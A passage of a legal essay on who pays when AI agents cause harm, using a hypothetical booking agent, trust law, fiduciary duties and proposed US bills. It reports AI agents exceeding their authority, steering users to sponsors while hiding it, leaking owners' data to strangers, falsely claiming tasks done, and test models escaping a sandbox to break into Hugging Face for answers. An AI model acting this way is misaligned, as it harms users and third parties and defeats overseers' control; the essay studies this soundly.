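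The bill would protect deployers more than developers, which it defines as those who design, code, produce, own or substantially modify the system. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was also a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and then try to recover the money from the developer.

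This backup rule could make Mara liable, because the bill's definition of a deployer covers anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes. If the provider went bankrupt, the band could apparently sue her for the full $20,000 although she had done nothing wrong, and her right to recover it from the provider would be worth little. She might avoid liability if the model developer also counted as a developer and could pay. A business that deploys AI can reasonably stand in for a missing supplier, since it can choose suppliers carefully and buy insurance, but the rule seems harsh on a consumer booking a flight.

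The AI LEAD Act was still a bill in late 2025, when Lanphear called it unlikely to pass in its current form. It will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the 119th Congress on January 3, 2027. If enacted as written, it would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier.

### Mara's claim against the maker

Under current product liability law, the provider would probably owe nothing for any of the three sums. Mara would have to pay the $4,800 fare herself unless she could recover the money under contract law or through another claim. An American court would probably treat her complaint as one about a product that did its job badly, and the European rules exclude her type of loss.

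The band would face the same exclusion for its $20,000. Arguing in Europe that the AI agent destroyed data when it cancelled the booking would not help, because the band lost the trip itself, not just the record of it. The data would not count anyway, since the band presumably travels for work. Under the AI LEAD Act, the missing confirmation step would give the band a good claim against the provider. If the band has formed a company, though, the company might not be able to sue, because the sponsors' summary lists only government lawyers and individuals as possible claimants.

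The $90 commission fits product liability worst. An AI agent that steers its user toward sellers who pay its provider may be working as designed and endangering nobody. Even under the AI LEAD Act, Mara would have to show that the commission cost her money, which she could not do if the fare was the same with or without it.

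## Can trust law make the provider loyal to the user?

Mara's complaint about the $90 commission fits trust law much better than product liability. Courts have used trust law for centuries to stop people who manage other people's property from making money on the side, even when the claimant has lost nothing.

In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). A grandmother might transfer $200,000 to her lawyer to pay for her grandson's education. The lawyer becomes the legal owner of the money, but she can spend it only on his education and must keep it apart from her own. If the lawyer goes bankrupt, her creditors cannot take it.

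American lawyers usually look up the rules in the Restatement (Third) of Trusts and the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that more than 30 states have adopted in some form. Under both, a trustee must act solely in the beneficiaries' interests. If the lawyer who is trustee buys a house from the trust for herself without permission, the grandson, as beneficiary, can have the sale undone even if she paid a fair price and meant well. She must also manage the property prudently, with reasonable care, skill and caution.

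### Could an AI agent be a trustee?

A trustee has to own the trust property and answer to the beneficiaries in court, and an AI agent can do neither. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes giving AI agents blockchain wallets, which don't require a bank account and work for anyone who has the cryptographic key. But a key gives control over money, not legal ownership, and a thief who copies the key has the same control. Xu accepts that even an AI agent inside a company or a trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

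In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum imagined trust companies relying more and more on software until somebody proposed leaving out the human trustee. One objection was that software could not compensate the beneficiaries, and Solum replied that insurance could. Another was that software could not deal with events the trust's creator had not foreseen, such as a beneficiary's sudden illness. He thought software might manage simple trusts if a person could take over in hard cases. Today's AI agents would handle unforeseen events much better than the software of 1992, but they still can't own the trust property. An arrangement in which a person takes over in hard cases also looks much like a human trustee using an AI assistant.

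### A trustee who uses an AI agent

Human trustees can use AI agents, but whether this counts as delegation affects who is liable for mistakes. *Delegation by trustee*, Illinois's version of section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, begins with a duty not to delegate decisions that involve judgment, but allows a trustee to delegate what a prudent trustee with similar skills would. The trustee must take care in choosing the delegate, setting the terms and periodically checking the work. Under Hawaii's *Delegation by trustee*, a trustee who does all this is not liable for what the delegate then does.

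In that situation, the beneficiaries lose their claim against the trustee but gain some protection from the delegate's own duty. Under West Virginia's *Delegation by trustee*, the delegate "owes a duty to the trust to exercise reasonable care". Software cannot owe that duty. New Hampshire's *Delegation by Trustee to an Agent* also permits delegation "to any person", which seems to rule out software.

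A trustee who lets an AI agent choose investments has therefore probably made the choices herself, using a tool, rather than delegated them. Picking a good product and reviewing it every quarter are then not a defense in themselves, though they would help show that she was prudent. They might not help if the AI agent sent the grandson's tuition money to a stranger, because a trustee who pays the wrong person must traditionally replace the money even if her mistake was reasonable.

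She could try to delegate to the provider instead, but the provider would have to accept, and a company that sells everyone the same subscription is unlikely to agree to manage a particular family's trust.

### When the provider holds the money

Mara's provider could be a trustee if it held property for her. Suppose she had paid $600 into a travel wallet, and the provider had promised to keep the money separate and spend it only on her trips. A court could find a trust even if nobody had used the word "trust". If the provider was free to mix the money with its own and had promised only to pay her back, it would owe her a debt, and she would have to compete with its other creditors if it went bankrupt.

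The terms of service may decide whether a provider holds a user's assets in trust or owns them. When the cryptocurrency lender Celsius went bankrupt, about 600,000 accounts in its "Earn" program held assets worth roughly $4.2 billion. In January 2023 the bankruptcy judge held that the assets belonged to Celsius because customers had accepted terms that transferred ownership to the company, though many had presumably never read them.

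Mara gave her provider her card details and the login to the shared travel account, which let it spend money and cancel bookings without owning either. She gave it no money to hold, so it is probably not a trustee in the strict sense. But people can owe fiduciary duties without being trustees, as company directors and legal agents do. A court would consider whether the provider had undertaken to act for Mara and whether she had relied on it to use its discretion for her benefit.

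A real trust could have spared Mara most or all of the $4,800 fare. If the wallet had contained only $600, the purchase would have failed. If it had contained $5,000, the provider would have spent trust money in a way Mara had forbidden, and a trustee who does that, even a careful one, must normally restore the money. The provider would owe Mara the full fare if she rejected the ticket, or about $4,200 if she took the flight. Without a trust, Mara bears the overspend unless the provider was her legal agent or she has another claim against it.

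### Giving up the $90

A fiduciary who makes an unauthorized profit must hand it over even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Lawyers call this remedy disgorgement or an account of profits. Under section 1002 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who commits a breach owes either the amount needed to restore the trust or the profit she made from the breach, whichever is larger. The beneficiary's informed consent is normally a defense.

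The classic case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease on a London-area market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The child lost nothing, because he could not have had the lease anyway. The court still made the trustee hand over the lease and the profits. It worried about what trustees would do if they could benefit from a failed renewal.

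*FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners*, a 2014 decision of the UK Supreme Court, is closer to Mara's situation. Cedar negotiated for investors buying a hotel in Monte Carlo for €211.5 million. The seller had agreed to pay Cedar a €10 million commission, which Cedar did not properly disclose to the investors. The court ruled that Cedar held the commission on trust for the investors, so the money was theirs from the moment Cedar received it. If Cedar had gone bankrupt, their claim to the money would have come ahead of those of its ordinary creditors.

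The provider would prefer a comparison with car dealers. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the same court considered dealers who arranged customers' loans and took commissions from the lenders, often without telling the customers. It held that the dealers owed no fiduciary duty, because a dealer is plainly trying to sell a car at a profit and never promises to put the customer first. One customer, Marcus Johnson, still recovered his dealer's £1,650.95 commission under consumer credit law, because the commission was 55% of the total charge for credit and its size helped make his relationship with the lender unfair.

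Mara's provider seems closer to Cedar than to a car dealer, because it had no seats of its own to sell and she asked it to choose among sellers for her. It would look more like a dealer if its app presented itself as a shop for partner airlines' flights. But a provider that advertises a personal assistant should have trouble arguing that everyone understood it was selling for the airlines.

The $90 commission could also help Mara recover the $4,800 she paid for the ticket. In English law, a buyer can sometimes cancel a contract if the seller secretly paid the buyer's fiduciary, and an American court might allow something similar. If the airline paid the commission knowing that the provider was acting for Mara and would hide it from her, she would have a much better argument for returning the ticket than the AI agent's mistake gives her. That knowledge would be hard to prove if the airline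 pays every booking site a standard commission and leaves disclosure to them.

Disgorgement is easy to calculate when a provider earns $90 on one ticket. It is harder if an airline pays the provider $5 million a year to rank its flights higher, because a court would have to decide how much of that to attribute to Mara's booking. Few people will sue over $90, so the remedy is more likely to matter when many users can bring their claims together.

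### Information fiduciaries

In the mid-2010s, Jack Balkin proposed extending fiduciary duties to technology companies, which he called "information fiduciaries". He argued that people have to trust companies such as Google and Facebook with sensitive information and cannot check what the companies do with it. Patients and clients are in a similar position with doctors and lawyers, who may not use what they learn against the people they serve. Balkin's later work with Ayres treats AI systems as risky agents.

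Balkin did not want information fiduciaries to owe their users everything a doctor owes a patient. They could still sell advertising, but they could not manipulate or betray their users. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a maps app that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for it, and calls this the best route. An AI agent that picks an airline for the commission does much the same thing, except that it also buys the ticket.

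In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that directors of such a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Directors of American companies owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes its money by collecting data and holding people's attention, what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Khan and Pozen also worry that the proposal would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

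Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would come before profit. He seems right about the legal conflict. Banks that act as trustees also have shareholders, but they cannot defend taking a beneficiary's money by saying that their shareholders wanted it. The objection about business models is harder to answer. A trustee bank openly charges a fee, whereas a company whose income depends on steering its users would have to break its duty routinely to keep earning.

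AI agents change the argument somewhat. Cheong and colleagues point out that fiduciary duties fit platforms awkwardly, partly because users rarely gave platforms specific tasks. People do give AI agents specific tasks, and a provider that charges $20 a month can carry them out without selling influence over the result. Khan and Pozen's objection still applies to a provider that offers its AI agent for free and earns its money from commissions. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for companies and advertisers whose interests an AI agent may serve while its user believes she alone is in control.

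### How loyal are the systems?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu et al., 2026) tested 23 language models in situations where a company's interest in promoting a sponsor conflicted with the user's interest. According to Cheong and colleagues' summary, most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Models also hid the sponsorship and promoted payday loans. They did this by omitting information and slanting their descriptions of the options, without explicit lies, which would make a breach of loyalty hard for a user to notice.

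*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, running each test 100 times per model. When the user asked to book a particular flight, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, brought up a sponsored alternative in 23% of trials and did not clearly disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those. When the user was in financial distress, the two OpenAI models recommended a payday lender in all 200 trials. The paper also found that users could defeat sponsored recommendations by asking for a table. This helps someone comparing flights in a chatbot, but Mara's AI agent never showed her any options.

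In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models given the goal of persuading people to choose sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for those books than for others. They also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. Without that goal, models described sponsored and other books in nearly identical language. This supports putting the duty of loyalty on the company that sets the goal, since the same kind of software can be fair or biased depending on its instructions.

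A provider with no conflict of interest could still supply a disloyal AI agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat access, and assigned each one to a human owner. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers used them normally and also tried to make them misbehave.

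Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure, including some in which AI agents obeyed people who were not their owners. In one case that Cheong and colleagues cite, an AI agent gave someone other than its owner 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank account details and medical records. In another, the AI agent recognized that it should consult its owner about a stranger's request, but complied anyway.

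The study was a laboratory search for weaknesses, so it can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The AI agents also resisted some of the attempts, for example by refusing to help with forged emails, and newer models may do better. But a trustee who gave a beneficiary's bank details to a stranger even once would be in serious trouble. Under fiduciary law, this kind of failure is mostly a matter of care and confidentiality rather than loyalty, because nobody at the provider profited from it.

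Some of the AI agents also reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. Trustees must keep proper accounts, and a user needs similar records to check whether her provider has been loyal. The provider would need to log what the system actually did and whom it dealt with, including any payments from sellers.

Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a procedure for companies that already owe fiduciary duties and want to automate some of their work. The designer studies the setting in which the system will operate, identifies the people it should serve and works out their best interests. The designer then has to make the system appropriately careful and loyal to those interests, and someone can audit the result against them.

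For a booking agent, most of this procedure seems manageable. Mara is the user, she wants a suitable flight for under $600, and the system should ignore commissions when it ranks the fares. It is harder when she shares an account with a band, because the designer must decide whether the agent also serves the band. The procedure can help a willing company meet a duty of loyalty, but it does not create that duty, so a provider that owed Mara no loyalty could ignore it.

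### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a federal law that would create such duties. His office published a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and he introduced the bill on July 21. His office's summary of the proposal, *AI AGENT Act*, argues that an AI agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

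The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), covers AI agents that users authorize to deal with online platforms that have more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to give the AI agents access on fair terms. In return, providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their AI agents could use the platforms' official interfaces. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules.

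Under the draft, an AI agent could not act in a way that foreseeably harms its user or conflicts with the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, record its actions in real time and let the user see the records. It could not pass its authority to another company's AI agent without the user's specific permission. Although these duties fall on the software, the provider would have to take reasonable measures to make sure the agent complies, and a pattern of violations would count against the provider. Users could not waive any of the duties, even by agreeing to terms of service.

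The $4,800 purchase would be an obvious breach, since it contradicted Mara's instructions. Whether the commission is a breach is less clear. The ban on self-dealing covers conduct that would "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Read literally, this does not cover the $90 commission, because the money went to the provider and Mara may have suffered no detriment. Trust law does not require detriment. A better argument is that a hidden commission conflicts with what a user would reasonably expect. The FTC could settle the point in its regulations.

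Mara could not sue under the draft, but she could complain to the FTC. The FTC would enforce the duties as it enforces its consumer protection rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. It can also ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks such rules. The draft would leave state law in force where the two did not conflict, so Mara could still sue under state law for breach of fiduciary duty and ask for the $90.

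Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill as introduced does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an AI agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. It also notes that the bill does not address AI agents that control the user's own browser. A provider might therefore be able to stay off the register by offering an agent that works this way, as Perplexity's Comet does, and avoiding the official interfaces.

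Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls checking whether an AI agent is loyal a very hard technical problem. A provider's system might pick a partner airline because of the commission, or because it wrongly inferred that the user liked that airline, and the purchase would look the same. Under Warner's draft, approval from a recognized certification body would create a presumption that the provider had complied. Goodman suggests that reliable records and auditing methods do not exist yet, although a law could push companies to develop them.

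The bill has not advanced. Warner introduced it as S. 5051, and it went to the Commerce Committee the same day, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that other AI bills have also made little progress in this Congress. Like the AI LEAD Act, the AI AGENT Act will lapse if it has not passed by January 3, 2027.

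### A fund for the band

A provider's loyalty to Mara would not help the band, but people also use trusts to set money aside to pay claims. A provider could transfer money to an independent trustee, who would pay people harmed by the provider's AI agents. If the provider went bankrupt, its other creditors could not take the fund.

Such a fund could pay the band the full $20,000. Its terms could cover pure economic loss and require no proof of carelessness, which would avoid the band's main problems in a negligence claim. A provider might not set up a fund voluntarily, but a legislature could require one, instead of or alongside insurance. Someone would still have to decide which claims were genuine. Xu suggests smart contracts, programs that hold money and release it when set conditions are met, but a program cannot easily determine whether a cancelled booking was a mistake or how much the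 band lost because of it.

The fund also has to be large enough. As part of its bankruptcy, Johns-Manville, an American asbestos company, set up a trust for people its products had made ill. The trust began work in 1988 and was short of cash within about two years. From 1995 it paid claimants 10% of the assessed value of their claims, and later cut the percentage further. At 10%, the band would get $2,000.

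Some scholars have looked to Roman law for another model. Enslaved people were legally property and could not own anything, but a master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium* and use it to run a business. If the business did not pay its debts, creditors could generally sue the master only up to the value of the fund. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), Ugo Pagallo discusses a digital version for machines that make contracts.

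This model would help Mara more than the band. If she had given her AI agent a fund of $600 and the law limited her liability to that amount, the airline could collect no more than $600 from her for the $4,800 ticket. The airline would need a way to learn about the limit before it sold the seat. The band had no contract with Mara or her AI agent, and for wrongs such as theft and property damage, Roman law instead required the master to pay for the harm or hand over the slave. A provider would choose to hand over a copy of its software, which would be worthless to the band as compensation.

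A company could also hold the fund. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, recalls Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 story of Personless Corporation, which buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and lets computers run the business. Dan-Cohen argued that the corporation would keep its legal status throughout. Shawn Bayern has since described how a founder might create a limited liability company with no members by putting software in charge and then withdrawing. Powell suggests this kind of company for autonomous systems.

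It is uncertain whether this works. The uniform statute on limited liability companies normally dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, though Bayern has argued that the founder can draft around such obstacles. Reyes has suggested that some blockchain organizations use a business trust, in which trustees hold a business for its investors. She argues that the law should treat automated businesses according to how they actually operate and who is involved.

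| Arrangement | Who owns the money | What the band could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that pays claims | An independent trustee | Up to $20,000, if the terms cover financial loss and the fund is large enough |
| Modern *peculium* | The user or provider who set it up | Probably nothing, unless a new law extends it beyond contracts |
| Company without members | The company | Up to $20,000, if the company is legally liable and has the money |

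A company without members would at least give the band someone to sue. But the band would still have to show that the company had committed a wrong and overcome the usual limits on claims for pure economic loss. Even if it won, the founder might have left only $500 in the company's account. Courts sometimes make owners pay the debts of a company they deliberately underfunded, but this one would have no owners, so the band would have to persuade a court to make the founder or the provider pay.

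## Who pays when nobody intended the harm?

If a rival musician had logged in to the travel account and cancelled the band's booking out of spite, the band could probably recover its $20,000 loss from him. Courts hesitate to compensate pure economic loss when the defendant was only careless, but they are much more willing when he deliberately interfered with someone else's contract. Mara's AI agent cancelled the same booking and caused the same loss, but neither Mara nor the provider intended the band to lose its trip, and the law does not treat software as capable of intent.

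Many torts and most serious crimes depend on what somebody intended or knew. If a criminal tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account, he has the intent and the software is his tool, so the existing law applies easily. The law has a gap when an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, but the people behind the agent neither asked for it nor knew about it.

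### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards on isolated virtual computers. They exploited a flaw in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet, then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. They obtained login credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test four days later, and has since written of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

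A person who did this would very probably have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. But the act's rules on break-ins require intentional access, even when the damage is accidental. A company usually commits such a crime through an employee who had the necessary intent, and OpenAI's account mentions no employee who wanted to attack Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit's view that Comet's user was the one accessing Amazon does not help identify someone with that intent, because no user had sent these models to Hugging Face.

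OpenAI did tell the models to attack test software, but it was entitled to attack that software. Tort law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who throws a stone at one person and hits a bystander is liable to the bystander. Intent transfers only if he meant to wrong the first person, and OpenAI had no wrongful intent.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, mentions a second incident, in which Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to police during testing. She also quotes Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor, who warns that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

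Weil's warning fits crimes that require intent, but it would be too broad if applied to civil law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could both apply. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence without proving that anyone meant to attack it. The two companies have cooperated on the investigation, so the incident may never reach court.

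### What a careful company would have done

One way to close the gap is to ask how a reasonable person would have behaved, rather than what anyone intended. Ayres and Balkin would apply this standard to the people and companies behind AI systems, so that using an AI agent in place of a person does not lower anyone's duty of care.

In defamation law, for example, an American public figure must normally prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, the chatbot has no knowledge in the legal sense, and its developer has probably never seen the sentence. The rule would therefore protect the developer almost every time. Under an objective standard, the court would consider whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from inventing accusations.

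When an AI agent causes harm, a claimant can look for carelessness in its design, deployment or supervision. The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence about supervision. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed in late May that AI agents were getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating with one another, and the hacking tests resumed. A court could judge whether this was careless without deciding what the models intended. It might find that it was, or that the warning signs look clearer now than they did in May.

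American judges sometimes express the standard of care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to omit a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose the provider's AI agent wrongly cancels someone else's booking once in 100,000 jobs, and the average victim loses $20,000. The expected loss is 20 cents per job. A confirmation step that appears only when the agent is about to cancel something it did not book would interrupt very few users, so it would probably cost less than 20 cents per job, which would make the provider careless under Hand's test for leaving it out.

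The provider could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors also lacked such a step. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply radios.

The provider might also argue that nobody could have foreseen a $4,800 purchase, but that was never very plausible and is now less so. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the safeguard failure that let OpenAI's Operator make an unauthorized purchase might also have allowed much larger ones.

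Negligence works less well when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. As with a design defect, a claimant who blames the model itself may have to show what the developer should have done differently in training, which even the developer may not know. She could argue that releasing the model was itself careless, but courts are usually more comfortable judging how a company carried out an activity than whether it should have carried it out.

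### Inferring intent from behavior

Courts could also treat an AI agent's behavior as intentional and attribute that intent to a person or company. Gervais and Nay (2026) propose this for particular legal purposes in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from Stanford's center for legal informatics. They argue that legal intent was never simply a description of someone's state of mind, so an AI agent's conduct can count as intentional without making the agent a legal person.

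They suggest five factors for deciding when to do this. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) summarize these factors for litigators in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*. The table applies them to the break-in at Hugging Face and to the band's booking.

| Factor | Hugging Face | The band's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative: how far the system went beyond its instructions | Large, since the models were supposed to attack test software | Large, since Mara asked only for a flight |
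| Goal persistence: whether the system kept pushing past obstacles | Very strong, over several days | Unclear without the logs |
| Inducement of reliance: whether its design encouraged trust or emotional attachment | Little, in an internal test | Some for Mara, none for the band |
| Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did | Moderate, because OpenAI had extensive records | Depends on what the provider recorded |
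| Deployment context: whether the setting was high-risk or involved vulnerable people | High-risk | Ordinary, apart from the access to other people's bookings |

While planning the Hugging Face attack, one AI agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but continued in order to get the solution. That note would look damning if an employee had written it. It is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave after deleting the database, because the Hugging Face agent wrote it while deciding what to do. Even so, a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what determines its behavior.

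The five factors are not yet a legal test, as Lee and colleagues point out, and they seem to mix the question of whether the harm was intentional with the question of whether somebody should pay for it. Persistence is decent evidence that a system was pursuing a goal. Opacity and the presence of vulnerable users are good reasons to make somebody pay, but weak evidence about intent. The first factor is also ambiguous evidence of intent, because the further an AI agent departs from its instructions, the more its act looks like its own initiative and the less it looks like something its user or developer intended.

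A court must still decide whose intent it has found. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) offer a method in *Operational Agency*. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several others, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, and the user's request was too general to show that he wanted the copying. They would examine how the system operated to learn about the human choices behind it. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight, and its safety features stand in for the standard of care. They would then graph how developers, deployers, users and AI systems each contributed to the harm, to apportion blame.

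This method is a sensible way to organize the evidence, especially when several companies blame one another, but it is less clear that it establishes intent. If a provider built an AI agent that pursued bookings relentlessly and gave it no confirmation step, those facts show that the provider ignored a risk, not that it wanted to cancel the band's trip. In most cases, a court using this method would probably still treat the harm as negligence, but with better evidence.

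*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional actor by looking for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. It argues that these properties depend on how developers design the system. Such a measurement could make inquiries into intent less subjective. It could also help settle whose intent matters, because a company that chose to build a more purposeful system would have trouble treating that purposefulness as an accident.

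Constructing intent is harder in criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Prosecutors must prove intent where the crime requires it. Jurors can still infer it from conduct, but it is much harder to infer what an executive wanted from what her company's software did. Constructing intent to shift a $20,000 loss from one party to another in a civil case is also much less drastic than using the same reasoning to send someone to prison.

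### Paying without fault

Strict liability does not depend on intent. American courts have long applied it to activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Driving kills many people, but it fails the second condition because almost everybody does it.

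Animals are a closer comparison in one respect, since they also act without instructions. An owner is strictly liable for physical harm by a wild animal such as a tiger. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous. If courts borrowed the rule on dogs, a provider would not automatically pay for its AI agent's first wrongful cancellation. Once it knew that the agent tended to make this mistake, it would pay for later ones, however careful it had been. That seems a reasonable compromise, although a provider could update the model every month and argue that what it knew about one version did not apply to the next.

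Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He would also allow punitive damages when an accident came close to a catastrophe too large to insure. Ohm likewise urged senators to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Whether advanced AI meets the Restatement's conditions is debatable. More than a billion people use it, which makes it look like a common activity. Weil's supporters can reply that only a few companies train frontier models, just as few people blast rock even though millions live in buildings whose foundations required it. The condition about physical harm is harder for most AI agents to meet. An agent that books flights does not create a highly significant risk of injury, though a system that can attack a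 hospital's computers may well do so.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model statute from the Future of Life Institute, would settle these questions for the worst accidents. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its statute has no force unless a legislature enacts it. The statute covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage, either in one event or over any 12 months. Developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, and could then divide the cost according to what each contributed. Deployers and users would be exempt from strict liability, though victims could still sue them for negligence.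 Contracts that shift the cost onto a developer's customers would be void.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), which would cover everyday harm more easily. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm by their AI agents even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan's press release of October 7, 2026, which Targeted News Service distributed, describes the text as a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction in Congress.

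Strict liability makes a company pay even when it could have done nothing more to prevent the harm, which is the usual objection to it. But if the company does not pay in such a case, the victim does, and she could not have prevented the harm either. The company at least chose to run the AI agent and expected to earn money from it.

Deciding which losses should count is harder. If Mara's AI agent buys the last cheap seat on a flight, it causes the next customer a financial loss, because that customer has to pay more. Nobody thinks the provider should compensate the customer, since a person who bought the same seat would have done nothing wrong. A strict liability law that covers financial harm therefore needs a limit besides causation. It could apply only where a person who did the same thing deliberately would have been liable, which would fit Weil's worry about conduct that is wrongful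 for humans but carries no liability when software does it. The court would still have to compare the AI agent with a person, but would not have to decide whether any company was careless.

Developers also object that they do not control everything their models do. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that both the developer and the business deploying a model shape its behavior. If a hotel removes every safeguard from an AI agent and gives it access to guests' credit cards, it seems unfair for the model developer to bear the whole loss. A law could let the developer recover a share from the hotel, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does among developers. The guests would then be compensated without waiting for the two companies to settle how to divide the loss.

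### "The AI did it" as a defense

California's AB 316, signed on October 13, 2025 and in effect since the start of 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because the law covers users, it would apply to Mara as well as to the provider and the model developer.

Lee and colleagues explain that the statute does not create strict liability and that it preserves other defenses, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The provider could not defend itself in a California court by saying that the AI agent cancelled the booking on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, that it had taken reasonable care, or that Mara should not have connected a shared account. Some of these arguments use the same facts as the banned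 defense, so judges will have to decide when a claim that the harm was unforeseeable amounts to that defense.

The federal government has so far preferred lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". As chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Ferguson has opposed new laws on AI agents. President Trump has suggested that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9 his administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

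This position works only if existing law is strong enough, and legal experts told Eastland it may not be. The Justice Department cannot prosecute a company for hacking if the statute requires intent and nobody had it. Civil claims are more promising, but few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be. If the administration wants creators to be liable for whatever they build, it probably needs Congress to pass a law saying so.

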